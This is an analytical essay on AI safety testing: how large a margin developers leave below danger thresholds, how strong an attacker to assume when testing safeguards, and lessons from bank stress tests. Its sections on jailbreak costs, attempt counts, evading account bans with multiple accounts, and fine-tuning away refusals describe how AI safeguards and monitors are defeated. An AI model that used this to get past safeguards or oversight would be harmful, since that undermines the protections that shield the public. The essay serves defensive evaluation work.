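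Outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers to bring out a dangerous ability, so the testers try to give the model the software, computing power and other additions that outsiders are likely to use. Ten testers working 40 hours a week for two weeks would spend 800 hours on a model, while 5,000 outsiders working two hours each would spend 10,000. Much of the outsiders' work would be duplicated, but only one of them has to find a better method and publish it.

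A missed alarm could leave a dangerous model in use without adequate safeguards, whereas a false alarm leads Google to do a closer assessment. Under the newsvendor rule, this difference in harm justifies a low alert threshold, even if most alarms are false.

### The EU Code and Anthropic's old schedule

The EU Code lets developers choose the size of the safety margin, but the margin has to account for possible improvements in models after an assessment, errors in the assessment itself, and safeguards failing because people find ways around them. An assessment may be wrong because of weak elicitation, for example, and the Code mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as a guide.

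A developer could base its margin on how accurate its past tests were. Suppose that, for five earlier models, outsiders eventually got 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2 and 3 times as far as the developer's own testers had. A margin of 2 would have been enough for four of the five models, and a margin of 3 for all of them. Five cases are few, but a margin based on them has better support than one chosen because it sounded cautious.

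Anthropic's 2023 policy set both a testing interval and a margin. Anthropic tested a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It also tested every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests had to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold testing interval, a model that had just passed would be tested again before it could become dangerous.

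In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months, to avoid rushed elicitation. In February 2026 it replaced the schedule with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together, and can include evidence that a single test would miss. However, a calendar schedule doesn't adjust when training speeds up, as a trigger based on compute would.

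### A worked case

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 32 hours. Ability doubles between one test and the next, and the tools that people build after release double it again. The developer should set its alert threshold at:

32 / (2 × 2) = 8 hours

A model that scores just under 8 hours today could have a successor that scores almost 16 hours by the next test. With better tools, that successor could do tasks of almost 32 hours. An alert at 16 hours would allow for only one of these two doublings.

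The calculation depends on the pace of progress, which has increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the latest detailed measurement from inside a developer. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If the developer chose its testing interval at the earlier pace, when ability doubled once between tests, the alert has to move:

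| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Growth between tests | Growth from later tools | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 times | 2 times | 8 hours |
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.5 times | 2 times | 6.5 hours |
| Twice as fast | 4 times | 2 times | 4 hours |
| 3 times as fast | 8 times | 2 times | 2 hours |

METR's estimate describes one company and uses a general index of ability, so converting it into hours gives only a rough figure. Even so, the alert changes a lot because growth compounds. If progress were twice as fast, the developer could instead keep the alert at 8 hours by testing twice as often. That may be hard, since each time horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

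Measurement error calls for a further reduction. If the true time horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, an alert at 4 hours should move to about 1.7 hours. But a developer that multiplies together the worst case for every error will usually leave too much margin, because independent random errors seldom all reach their worst at once. Suppose the score could be off by a factor of 2.3 and the forecast of progress by a factor of 2, each with the same confidence. Multiplying them gives 4.6. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the logarithm of the joint factor is the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms, which makes the joint factor about 3. The developer still has to allow for all of the expected growth, because it does not cancel out.

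A margin that looks large in task length may also be small in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling in length. An alert set at 3 minutes for a danger threshold of 30 minutes would therefore leave hardly any margin, even though the threshold is ten times as long.

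By this calculation, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would have triggered even the 8-hour alert in February 2026. The developer would then have to assess every leading model closely, but the standard tests could not measure how near each one was to 32 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. An alert threshold is useful partly because it can be set within the range the tests can measure. Once models pass that range, the developer needs harder tests or a rule for acting without a clear result.

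### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A developer with an uncertain result can act when the low end of the range passes the danger threshold, when the best estimate does, or when the high end does. Opus 4.6's range was 5.3 to 66 hours, with a best estimate of 12. Only the high end passes a threshold of 32 hours, so a developer would add safeguards only if its rule was to act whenever it could not rule out danger.

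The stricter rule, which requires a developer to act until it can rule out danger, also gives the developer a better incentive to test well, because precise tests can spare it unnecessary safeguards. A developer that has to act only on proof of danger can avoid safeguards by testing badly.

OpenAI applied the stricter rule to Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. OpenAI then tightened security with isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of its weights. Monitors read Astra's reasoning and could alert a security team to interrupt the model. OpenAI also promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organizations in testing. A White House official confirmed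 that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Confirmation took 25 days. On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the company worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In the experts' assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

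The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. OpenAI therefore did not wait for a demonstration of every part of the definition. That was reasonable, because a model that can break into a leading browser and an operating system can probably break into other systems.

Between the two announcements, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to respect restrictions on its own actions. One test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added decoys that a model could attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it deserves less weight for a model that can sandbag undetected. On August 28, after setting stricter security requirements, OpenAI restarted a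 large training run it had held back. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked with a Critical model for 25 days under weaker controls. Acting early caused some delay, and in this case the suspicion proved correct. But "cannot rule out" is a usable rule only if some result could rule the danger out, and OpenAI did not say what that result would have been. Unless that result is specified, a cautious company could apply the rule to every new model, and a less cautious one could drop it whenever it became inconvenient.

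Anthropic has faced a similar choice about the automation of AI research, where its threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's best estimate was almost exactly a doubling, with a range that included lower and higher values. In a filing before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. With an alert at one and a half times the earlier pace, the company could have prepared before this disagreement arose. Outsiders cannot check how close Anthropic is to the threshold, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

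### When written tests overstate the danger

All of this assumes that the test understates what a model can do in the world. For biological weapons, the test may overstate it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8 percent right on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. Virologists got 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. Based on these scores, a novice using that model might seem to have expert help.

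*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that was true. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could spend four hours each weekday in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

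The five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) did so. The difference could easily be due to chance.

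The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, those with models succeeded 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for the others, and finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They struggled most with the DNA task, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

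So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of completing the central tasks by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. At the top of that range, the 6.6 percent success rate without models would rise to about 15.5 percent with them. A developer that wants a margin should use that higher figure, since the finding of "no significant difference" does not rule it out.

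*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) casts doubt on the explanation that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. By the original count, 56 people with models had chosen the right DNA pieces, and only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to assemble the pieces correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the manual work could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, which would make 41 percent too high for the rest. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same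 mistakes.

The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users. An expert can spot a wrong answer that a novice might follow for a week, and can then ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because better tools could make the models more useful. But their participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or carry out the whole process, so real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out.

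Those obstacles are one reason why danger may rise more slowly than laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered the possibility that models would make novices five times as successful in a future repeat of the trial. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Models already help more on digital tasks than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

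A developer could use this evidence to argue for a smaller margin on written biology tests, since these tests already overstate what novices can do. That argument was stronger in 2025, because the overstatement shrinks as models give better advice, and nobody has measured how much of it remains. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four leading models while it was running.

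In the essay METR published, one of the trial's researchers proposes running such trials about twice a year and using written tests for models released in between. A developer would accept some extra risk for a few months and tighten its safeguards if a trial went badly. This works only if the developer can still change the safeguards. Once it has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the margin at release has to cover every later improvement in tools and skill.

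## How strong an attacker to assume when safeguards are tested

A safeguard that passes a test has withstood a limited number of attempts by an attacker with limited skill, time, money and access. A richer or more patient attacker might still get through. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, some in minutes and others in hours. Developers therefore learn more from measuring the resources needed to break a safeguard than from asking whether anyone can break it. They can then compare the result with the resources of the attackers in their threat models.

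### The attacker's budget

Skill determines whether an attacker can find new weaknesses or only copy known ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. A good score shows that a model can resist people who use familiar methods, but it is weak evidence that the model can resist an expert. Models also earn credit for answering harmless requests, so they can't get a top score by refusing everything.

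Time and attempts are separate settings because software can send thousands of requests in an hour, while a person working by hand might send fifty in an afternoon. Money can make up for a shortage of almost anything else because it buys computing power, extra accounts and other people's skill.

An attacker's access is what they can see and change. Ordinary users see only a model's answers, while someone who has its weights can retrain it and switch off any separate monitors. Official testers often get more access than a real attacker would have. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. This helps testers find in weeks what might take outsiders years. But if an attack works only because of the extra access, the developer has to judge whether outsiders could discover it.

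The attacker assumed in safeguard tests should also fit the threat model. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours at $200 an hour, it costs $1,400, less than 0.1% of a $2 million budget. The team's main problem would be finding a willing expert. If a developer assumes a well-funded team when it tests capabilities but a casual user when it tests safeguards, it hasn't tested the safeguards against the threat it described.

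### Why the number of attempts matters

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then n attempts succeed at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological or chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives this rate, p, for many models. The table shows the formula applied to its results for two models from November 2026.

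| Model and type of request | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |

Halving the success rate only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. For biological requests, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 11 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 24 on GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference means little to an attacker whose software can make thousands of attempts, unless the developer notices the attempts.

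Real attempts are not independent, however. In one set of totals from Gray Swan's contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each. About 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,260 of them would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26 percent, ever did, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others probably gave up early, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap too.

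These differences can make the formula far too pessimistic about a single attacker. Suppose 6.2 percent of attackers always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate per attempt is still 6.2 percent, but an attacker's chance of succeeding within ten attempts is also 6.2 percent. If attackers differ in skill and don't learn, the chance after ten attempts is between 6.2 percent and the formula's 47 percent. Learning raises it, because an attacker who studies each refusal makes better attempts later. A developer also faces many attackers. Even if only 6.2 percent of them can ever succeed, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 50 does, and that person can tell the others how.

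Monitoring has the opposite effect, because a developer can ban an attacker who keeps trying. Say each attempt has a 6.2 percent chance of success, and the developer bans the account after one in five failures. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

0.062 / (1 − 0.938 × 0.8) = 25 percent

An attacker can't raise this figure by being patient, but can raise it by using more accounts. With ten accounts that the developer fails to link to each other, the attacker's chance of success is 94 percent. A test of monitoring therefore has to specify how many accounts the attacker has.

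The number of attempts also limits what testers can conclude when every attempt fails. If N independent attempts all fail, testers can rule out a success rate above about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which would give an attacker who also made 300 attempts a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 3 percent chance of success, testers would need about 10,000 attempts without a success. As a rough rule, testers need to be as skilled as the attacker and make 100 times as many attempts for that level of assurance.

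### Hours, dollars and bounties

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. This is harder than getting a single harmful answer, and more relevant to a weapon that takes many steps to make. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older one, using a publicly known weakness. The newer one required a new attack and took them over seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

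Safeguards have improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The newest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Davies calls hours a rough measure and attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defenses. More capable models were only slightly harder to break.

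The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team more recently took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because that result concerned biology and the attackers may have improved. If new tools let an expert work twice as fast, an unchanged safeguard that once lasted eight hours will last about four. To tell whether safeguards weakened or attackers improved, testers would need to attack an old model again with their new tools.

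A price in dollars is easier to compare with an attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated set of known methods. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. In July 2026, finding one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either would probably cost more than $14,000.

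These prices assume an attacker who makes little effort and relies on the software. For some models, an expert's help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also withheld some of the attacks it knew, and it describes its results as a floor. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the prices. That comparison also matters for overall safety, because an attacker who can choose between models will pay $58 instead of $14,000. A developer with strong safeguards can still overestimate how much those safeguards reduce the danger if a similarly capable model is easy to break.

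Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, let developers test safeguards against many people. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a one-week contest with eight levels, each requiring an answer about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 conversations. One team passed all the levels with a universal jailbreak, and four teams shared $55,000. A typical participant fell far short of passing every level, so a test with ten average participants would probably have missed the universal jailbreak.

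Later programs offered larger single prizes. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty program that covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions, with testing from late April to late July 2026, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

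An unclaimed jailbreak bounty is weaker evidence that safeguards work than the size of the prize suggests. An expert with a 5 percent chance of winning $25,000 would earn $1,250 on average, which pays for about six hours at $200 an hour. Some people will work longer for the reputation or the challenge, but bounty programs also impose restrictions that criminals don't face. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave objects that these programs accept only approved applicants, require them to sign non-disclosure agreements and don't show them how the company will grade their findings.

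Developers could make their tests easier to interpret by publishing how much effort went into them. OpenAI describes rounds of internal and external jailbreak testing for Astra, including checks that old attacks no longer work and new attacks by its latest automated attackers. Its safety overview does not give the number of hours, attempts or testers, so readers can't tell how much attack effort Astra resisted.

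### How serious a jailbreak is

The time it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm it could do, and developers and outsiders often disagree about that harm. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the examples didn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also pointed out that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable its other safeguards. A test that counts every forbidden answer as a success will therefore overstate the danger if many of the answers are useless.

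The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks in November 2026. It grades them by how much they add to an attacker's capabilities, how wide a range of uses they have and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

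Anthropic had published a draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity in July, and its details show how such ratings can work. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working on it with Anthropic, after a dispute over US export controls on Fable 5 showed that the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks. The draft scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
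- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic can raise a level when the formula seems to understate the risk, for example because no fix will be available soon, but it cannot lower one.

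Capability gain depends on the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. Comparing a model with the tools available at the time makes sense for deciding which weakness to fix first, but it would be too lenient for a capability threshold.

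A rating can also rise suddenly. A method that takes specialists months to find scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. A developer that waited for the higher rating would start repairs after attackers already had the method. The scale also covers only weaknesses that someone has found, so a model with one serious jailbreak found in 500 hours of testing may be safer than a model with none found in five hours.

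### When the adversary has the weights

Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good software for training models, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A team led by Eric Wallace played the attacker and tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

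The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

Few criminals could match that budget, but the assumption was reasonable because nobody can recall published weights. AISI found that basic methods can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so testing those refusals would have been almost pointless. The study instead measured what the model could do without them. Its weakness is that it assumes a fixed budget while prices fall. If the cost of the same training halves every year, a $4 million project in 2025 costs $500,000 in 2028. A developer should therefore choose a budget that accounts for the whole period in which the model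 will be useful to an attacker.

### Testing against known attackers

The Bank of England bases the attackers in its cybersecurity tests on real ones. Under CBEST, a program it launched in 2014, an accredited intelligence company investigates who might attack a particular financial firm, what they want and how they usually work, then turns its findings into scenarios. Accredited testers imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. The aim is to find and fix weaknesses, so the firm gets a repair plan rather than a pass or fail.

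The severity of the test depends on intelligence about who might attack the firm. A payment company that a state's hackers have targeted faces a patient, well-equipped opponent in the test, while a small insurer might face a criminal gang that wants a quick ransom. Using intelligence this way makes it harder for a firm to choose an opponent it can easily beat. It also gives managers less reason to dismiss the result as unrealistic, since the attackers exist and have used similar methods elsewhere.

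Intelligence about the past can still miss a new kind of attacker, and testers have less time than a state does. The European Union's version of the program, TIBER-EU, partly makes up for the lack of time with "leg-ups". If the testers can't get into a network in the time available, the firm may let them in so they can test the next line of defense. The active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, compared with the seven hours of expert effort that AISI reported for its harder target.

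AI developers can switch off some safeguards so that testers can examine the others separately, as OpenAI did for AISI's tests. Suppose a model's refusals stop 95 percent of attacks and a monitor stops 95 percent of the rest. Together they let through one attack in 400. But if attackers learn to get past the refusals every time, the monitor lets through one in 20. A test with the refusals switched off would reveal this, but a test of the whole system might not.

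Threat intelligence is harder to transfer from banking to AI. Banks suffer attacks every day and share information about them, so an intelligence company has plenty of cases to study. AI developers can see some misuse of their own services, particularly fraud and hacking, and could model realistic test attackers on those records. For biological weapons they have only a few historical cases, and someone planning such an attack would try to leave no trace. If a developer relied only on detected misuse, its test attacker would be bad at avoiding detection.

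### Realistic or strongest conceivable

An attacker with unlimited resources is a poor standard for testing a model that runs on its developer's own computers. AISI has broken every system it tested, so a model that can be broken for $58 would get the same verdict as one that resists $14,000 of attacks. The developer would also learn little about what to fix first. If the developer tried to meet the standard by making the model refuse every doubtful request, it would block much legitimate work, especially in cyber defense.

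A realistic attacker is a better test for these models, provided the test covers everyone in the threat model. For fraud, that may be thousands of people with little skill who share methods online. For a new biological weapon, it is a well-funded team that can hire an expert and work for a year. The developer also needs a reason to believe it can respond in time. If an attacker finds a jailbreak after seven hours of work and the developer takes another three days to notice and fix it, the attacker may have enough time to get a complete set of instructions, but not to carry out a long series of cyberattacks. Faster detection can then reduce the danger more than doubling the time it takes to break the safeguard.

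Testers should assume the strongest attacker when the developer can't correct a mistake. Published weights are the clearest case, because attackers can make unlimited attempts without being watched. The same applies when a single successful attack could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices. Testers still need to define "strongest", for example as the best team that $10 million could assemble over five years. Otherwise they could always imagine a stronger attacker, and no result would count as a pass.

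Developers can avoid some of this choice by raising the attacker's budget in stages until the safeguard fails, just as a reverse stress test raises a bank's losses. If a safeguard fails after 40 expert hours, the developer can publish that figure and explain which attackers it expects to have less expert time. Someone who disagrees about the attackers can still use the result. The figure needs regular updates. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defenses improve, and a method that took an expert 40 hours to find may take everyone else 15 minutes to copy.

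## Evidence that institutions choose scenarios that are too mild

Banks and their supervisors have repeatedly tested against conditions milder than the ones that followed. This optimism bias has at least three causes. After calm years, people may honestly underestimate the danger. They may also benefit from passing the test. Or they may accept a harsh scenario but adjust the model that estimates the resulting losses until the result is acceptable. More data can correct an honest mistake, but it does little to counter incentives such as a bonus that depends on a good result.

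Each cause should produce different evidence. Honest misjudgment should affect people who gain nothing from a good result as much as people who do. If incentives are a cause, those with the most to lose should make the mildest assumptions. If banks adjust their models to get the result they want, the models should change most where the old ones would have produced the worst results.

### Calm years and comfortable incentives

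*Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) gives evidence for the first two causes. Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, blamed much of the problem on "disaster myopia", the habit of discounting rare events more heavily the longer ago they happened.

British rules required banks to simulate stress that occurs once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the largest annual fall in output was 1.4 percent. In the full record since 1857, the average once-in-25-years fall was 3.8 percent. Output fell by more than 4 percent in 2009, so a bank that relied on recent data would have prepared for a recession about a third as deep as the real one.

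The error was larger for more extreme events. Haldane calculated what insurance against falling share prices would have cost in 2007 if the seller had assumed that the calm decade was normal. Insurance against any fall would have been underpriced by about 45 percent, and insurance that paid out only after prices had halved by nearly 90 percent. Banks also tended to look at their own losses in isolation. When Haldane assumed that other banks were in trouble too, the median estimate of the risk to British banks rose by about 40 percent.

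Haldane concedes that the tests the authorities required also relied too heavily on the calm years. Officials had no bonuses that depended on the results, which suggests an honest misjudgment.

But Haldane also describes a seminar a few years before the crisis, at which officials asked bankers why their stress scenarios were so mild. One banker answered that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. None of the other bankers disagreed. This is one official's recollection, but the banker said it to the officials the stress tests were meant to satisfy.

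The banker's reasoning holds for shareholders too. If a bank has $6 billion of capital, its shareholders lose $6 billion whether the bank's losses are $6 billion or $20 billion, because creditors or taxpayers bear the rest. Preparing for the larger loss would cost the shareholders money and mostly benefit other people. An AI developer is in a similar position with a pandemic or a large cyberattack, since the damage could far exceed what the company is worth.

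### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy or guarantee American mortgages, passed a government stress test in all 24 quarters it was in force, the last in mid-2008. In September 2008 the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, to find out what had gone wrong.

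The law required the regulator to base the scenario on the worst mortgage losses that any sizable region had suffered. The regulator chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and assumed that house prices everywhere would follow the path they had taken in that part of the country from 1984. In the scenario, prices rose by 2 percent over the first two and a half years and later fell by 11 percent from their peak. When the national slump came, prices fell by 18 percent on the regulator's index and by 31 percent on the index that the Federal Reserve uses. The early rise made the scenario milder still, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

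The model that predicted defaults from house prices was also out of date. The regulator had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it, although lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted.

Frame and colleagues corrected the scenario and the model separately, then together. The table shows when the test would first have required more capital against these mortgages than the legal minimum of 0.45 percent.

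| Model | House prices in the scenario | First warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The regulator's scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | The regulator's scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Original | Actual prices after 2006 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Actual prices after 2006 | Late 2006 |

The original test gave its warning in the quarter when the companies failed. Correcting either the scenario or the model would have brought the warning forward by about nine months, and correcting both would have done so by almost two years.

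Honest misjudgment explains most of this. Credit rating agencies and most investors missed the danger too, and the data contained no earlier nationwide fall in house prices. Frame and colleagues also argue that a scenario milder than reality does not by itself make a test bad, because a test harsh enough to prevent every failure might cost more than it saved. They are more critical of the assumption that prices would rise first.

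They suggest that transparency may have helped keep the model out of date. The law required the regulator to publish the whole model, including its parameters, which made any change cumbersome. Publishing a rule makes it easier to see when the rule is quietly weakened, as with the Federal Reserve's scenarios, but it can also discourage necessary updates. An AI developer that publishes its test settings would also need to publish a date for revising them.

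### European banks that passed and then failed

European supervisors stress-tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In July 2011 the French-Belgian lender Dexia passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 percent, about twice the pass mark, but governments had to rescue it in October. The Spanish lender Bankia also passed that year, and Spain nationalized it in May 2012.

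These failures happened partly because the scenarios tested the wrong danger. Dexia ran out of short-term funding, but the test measured capital, so Dexia might still have passed if the scenario had included a deeper recession. Neither scenario included a default by a European government, although Greece imposed heavy losses on its private creditors in March 2012.

Supervisors had a reason of their own to avoid such a scenario. Judge explains that they hesitate to run public tests that may reveal bad news unless they can limit the damage. American supervisors could run a rigorous test in early 2009 because Congress had already provided $700 billion, some of which could go to any bank that fell short. Europe had no comparable fund in 2010 or 2011. A published scenario in which a euro country defaulted might have frightened investors, and supervisors could not have promised to cover the shortfalls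 it revealed. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, but it suggests that a supervisor with no stake in any bank's profits can still prefer a mild test.

*Back-testing European stress tests* (Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon, 2017) compared the results of the 2011 tests with later outcomes. The banks' projections only weakly predicted their later losses. Most of the predictive power came from the baseline scenario, which was meant to describe normal conditions but was still too optimistic.

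### Models that offset a harsher scenario

In European stress tests, supervisors write the scenario but banks use their own models to calculate the losses. A bank can therefore face a harsher scenario and still report much the same result. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, looked for this in the 2014 and 2016 tests.

The European Banking Authority publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country and type of loan. Niepmann and Stebunovs used these rates to estimate how each bank's projected losses responded to growth, inflation and unemployment in each stress test. This let them run the 2016 scenario through a bank's 2014 model and compare the resulting losses with those from its 2016 model.

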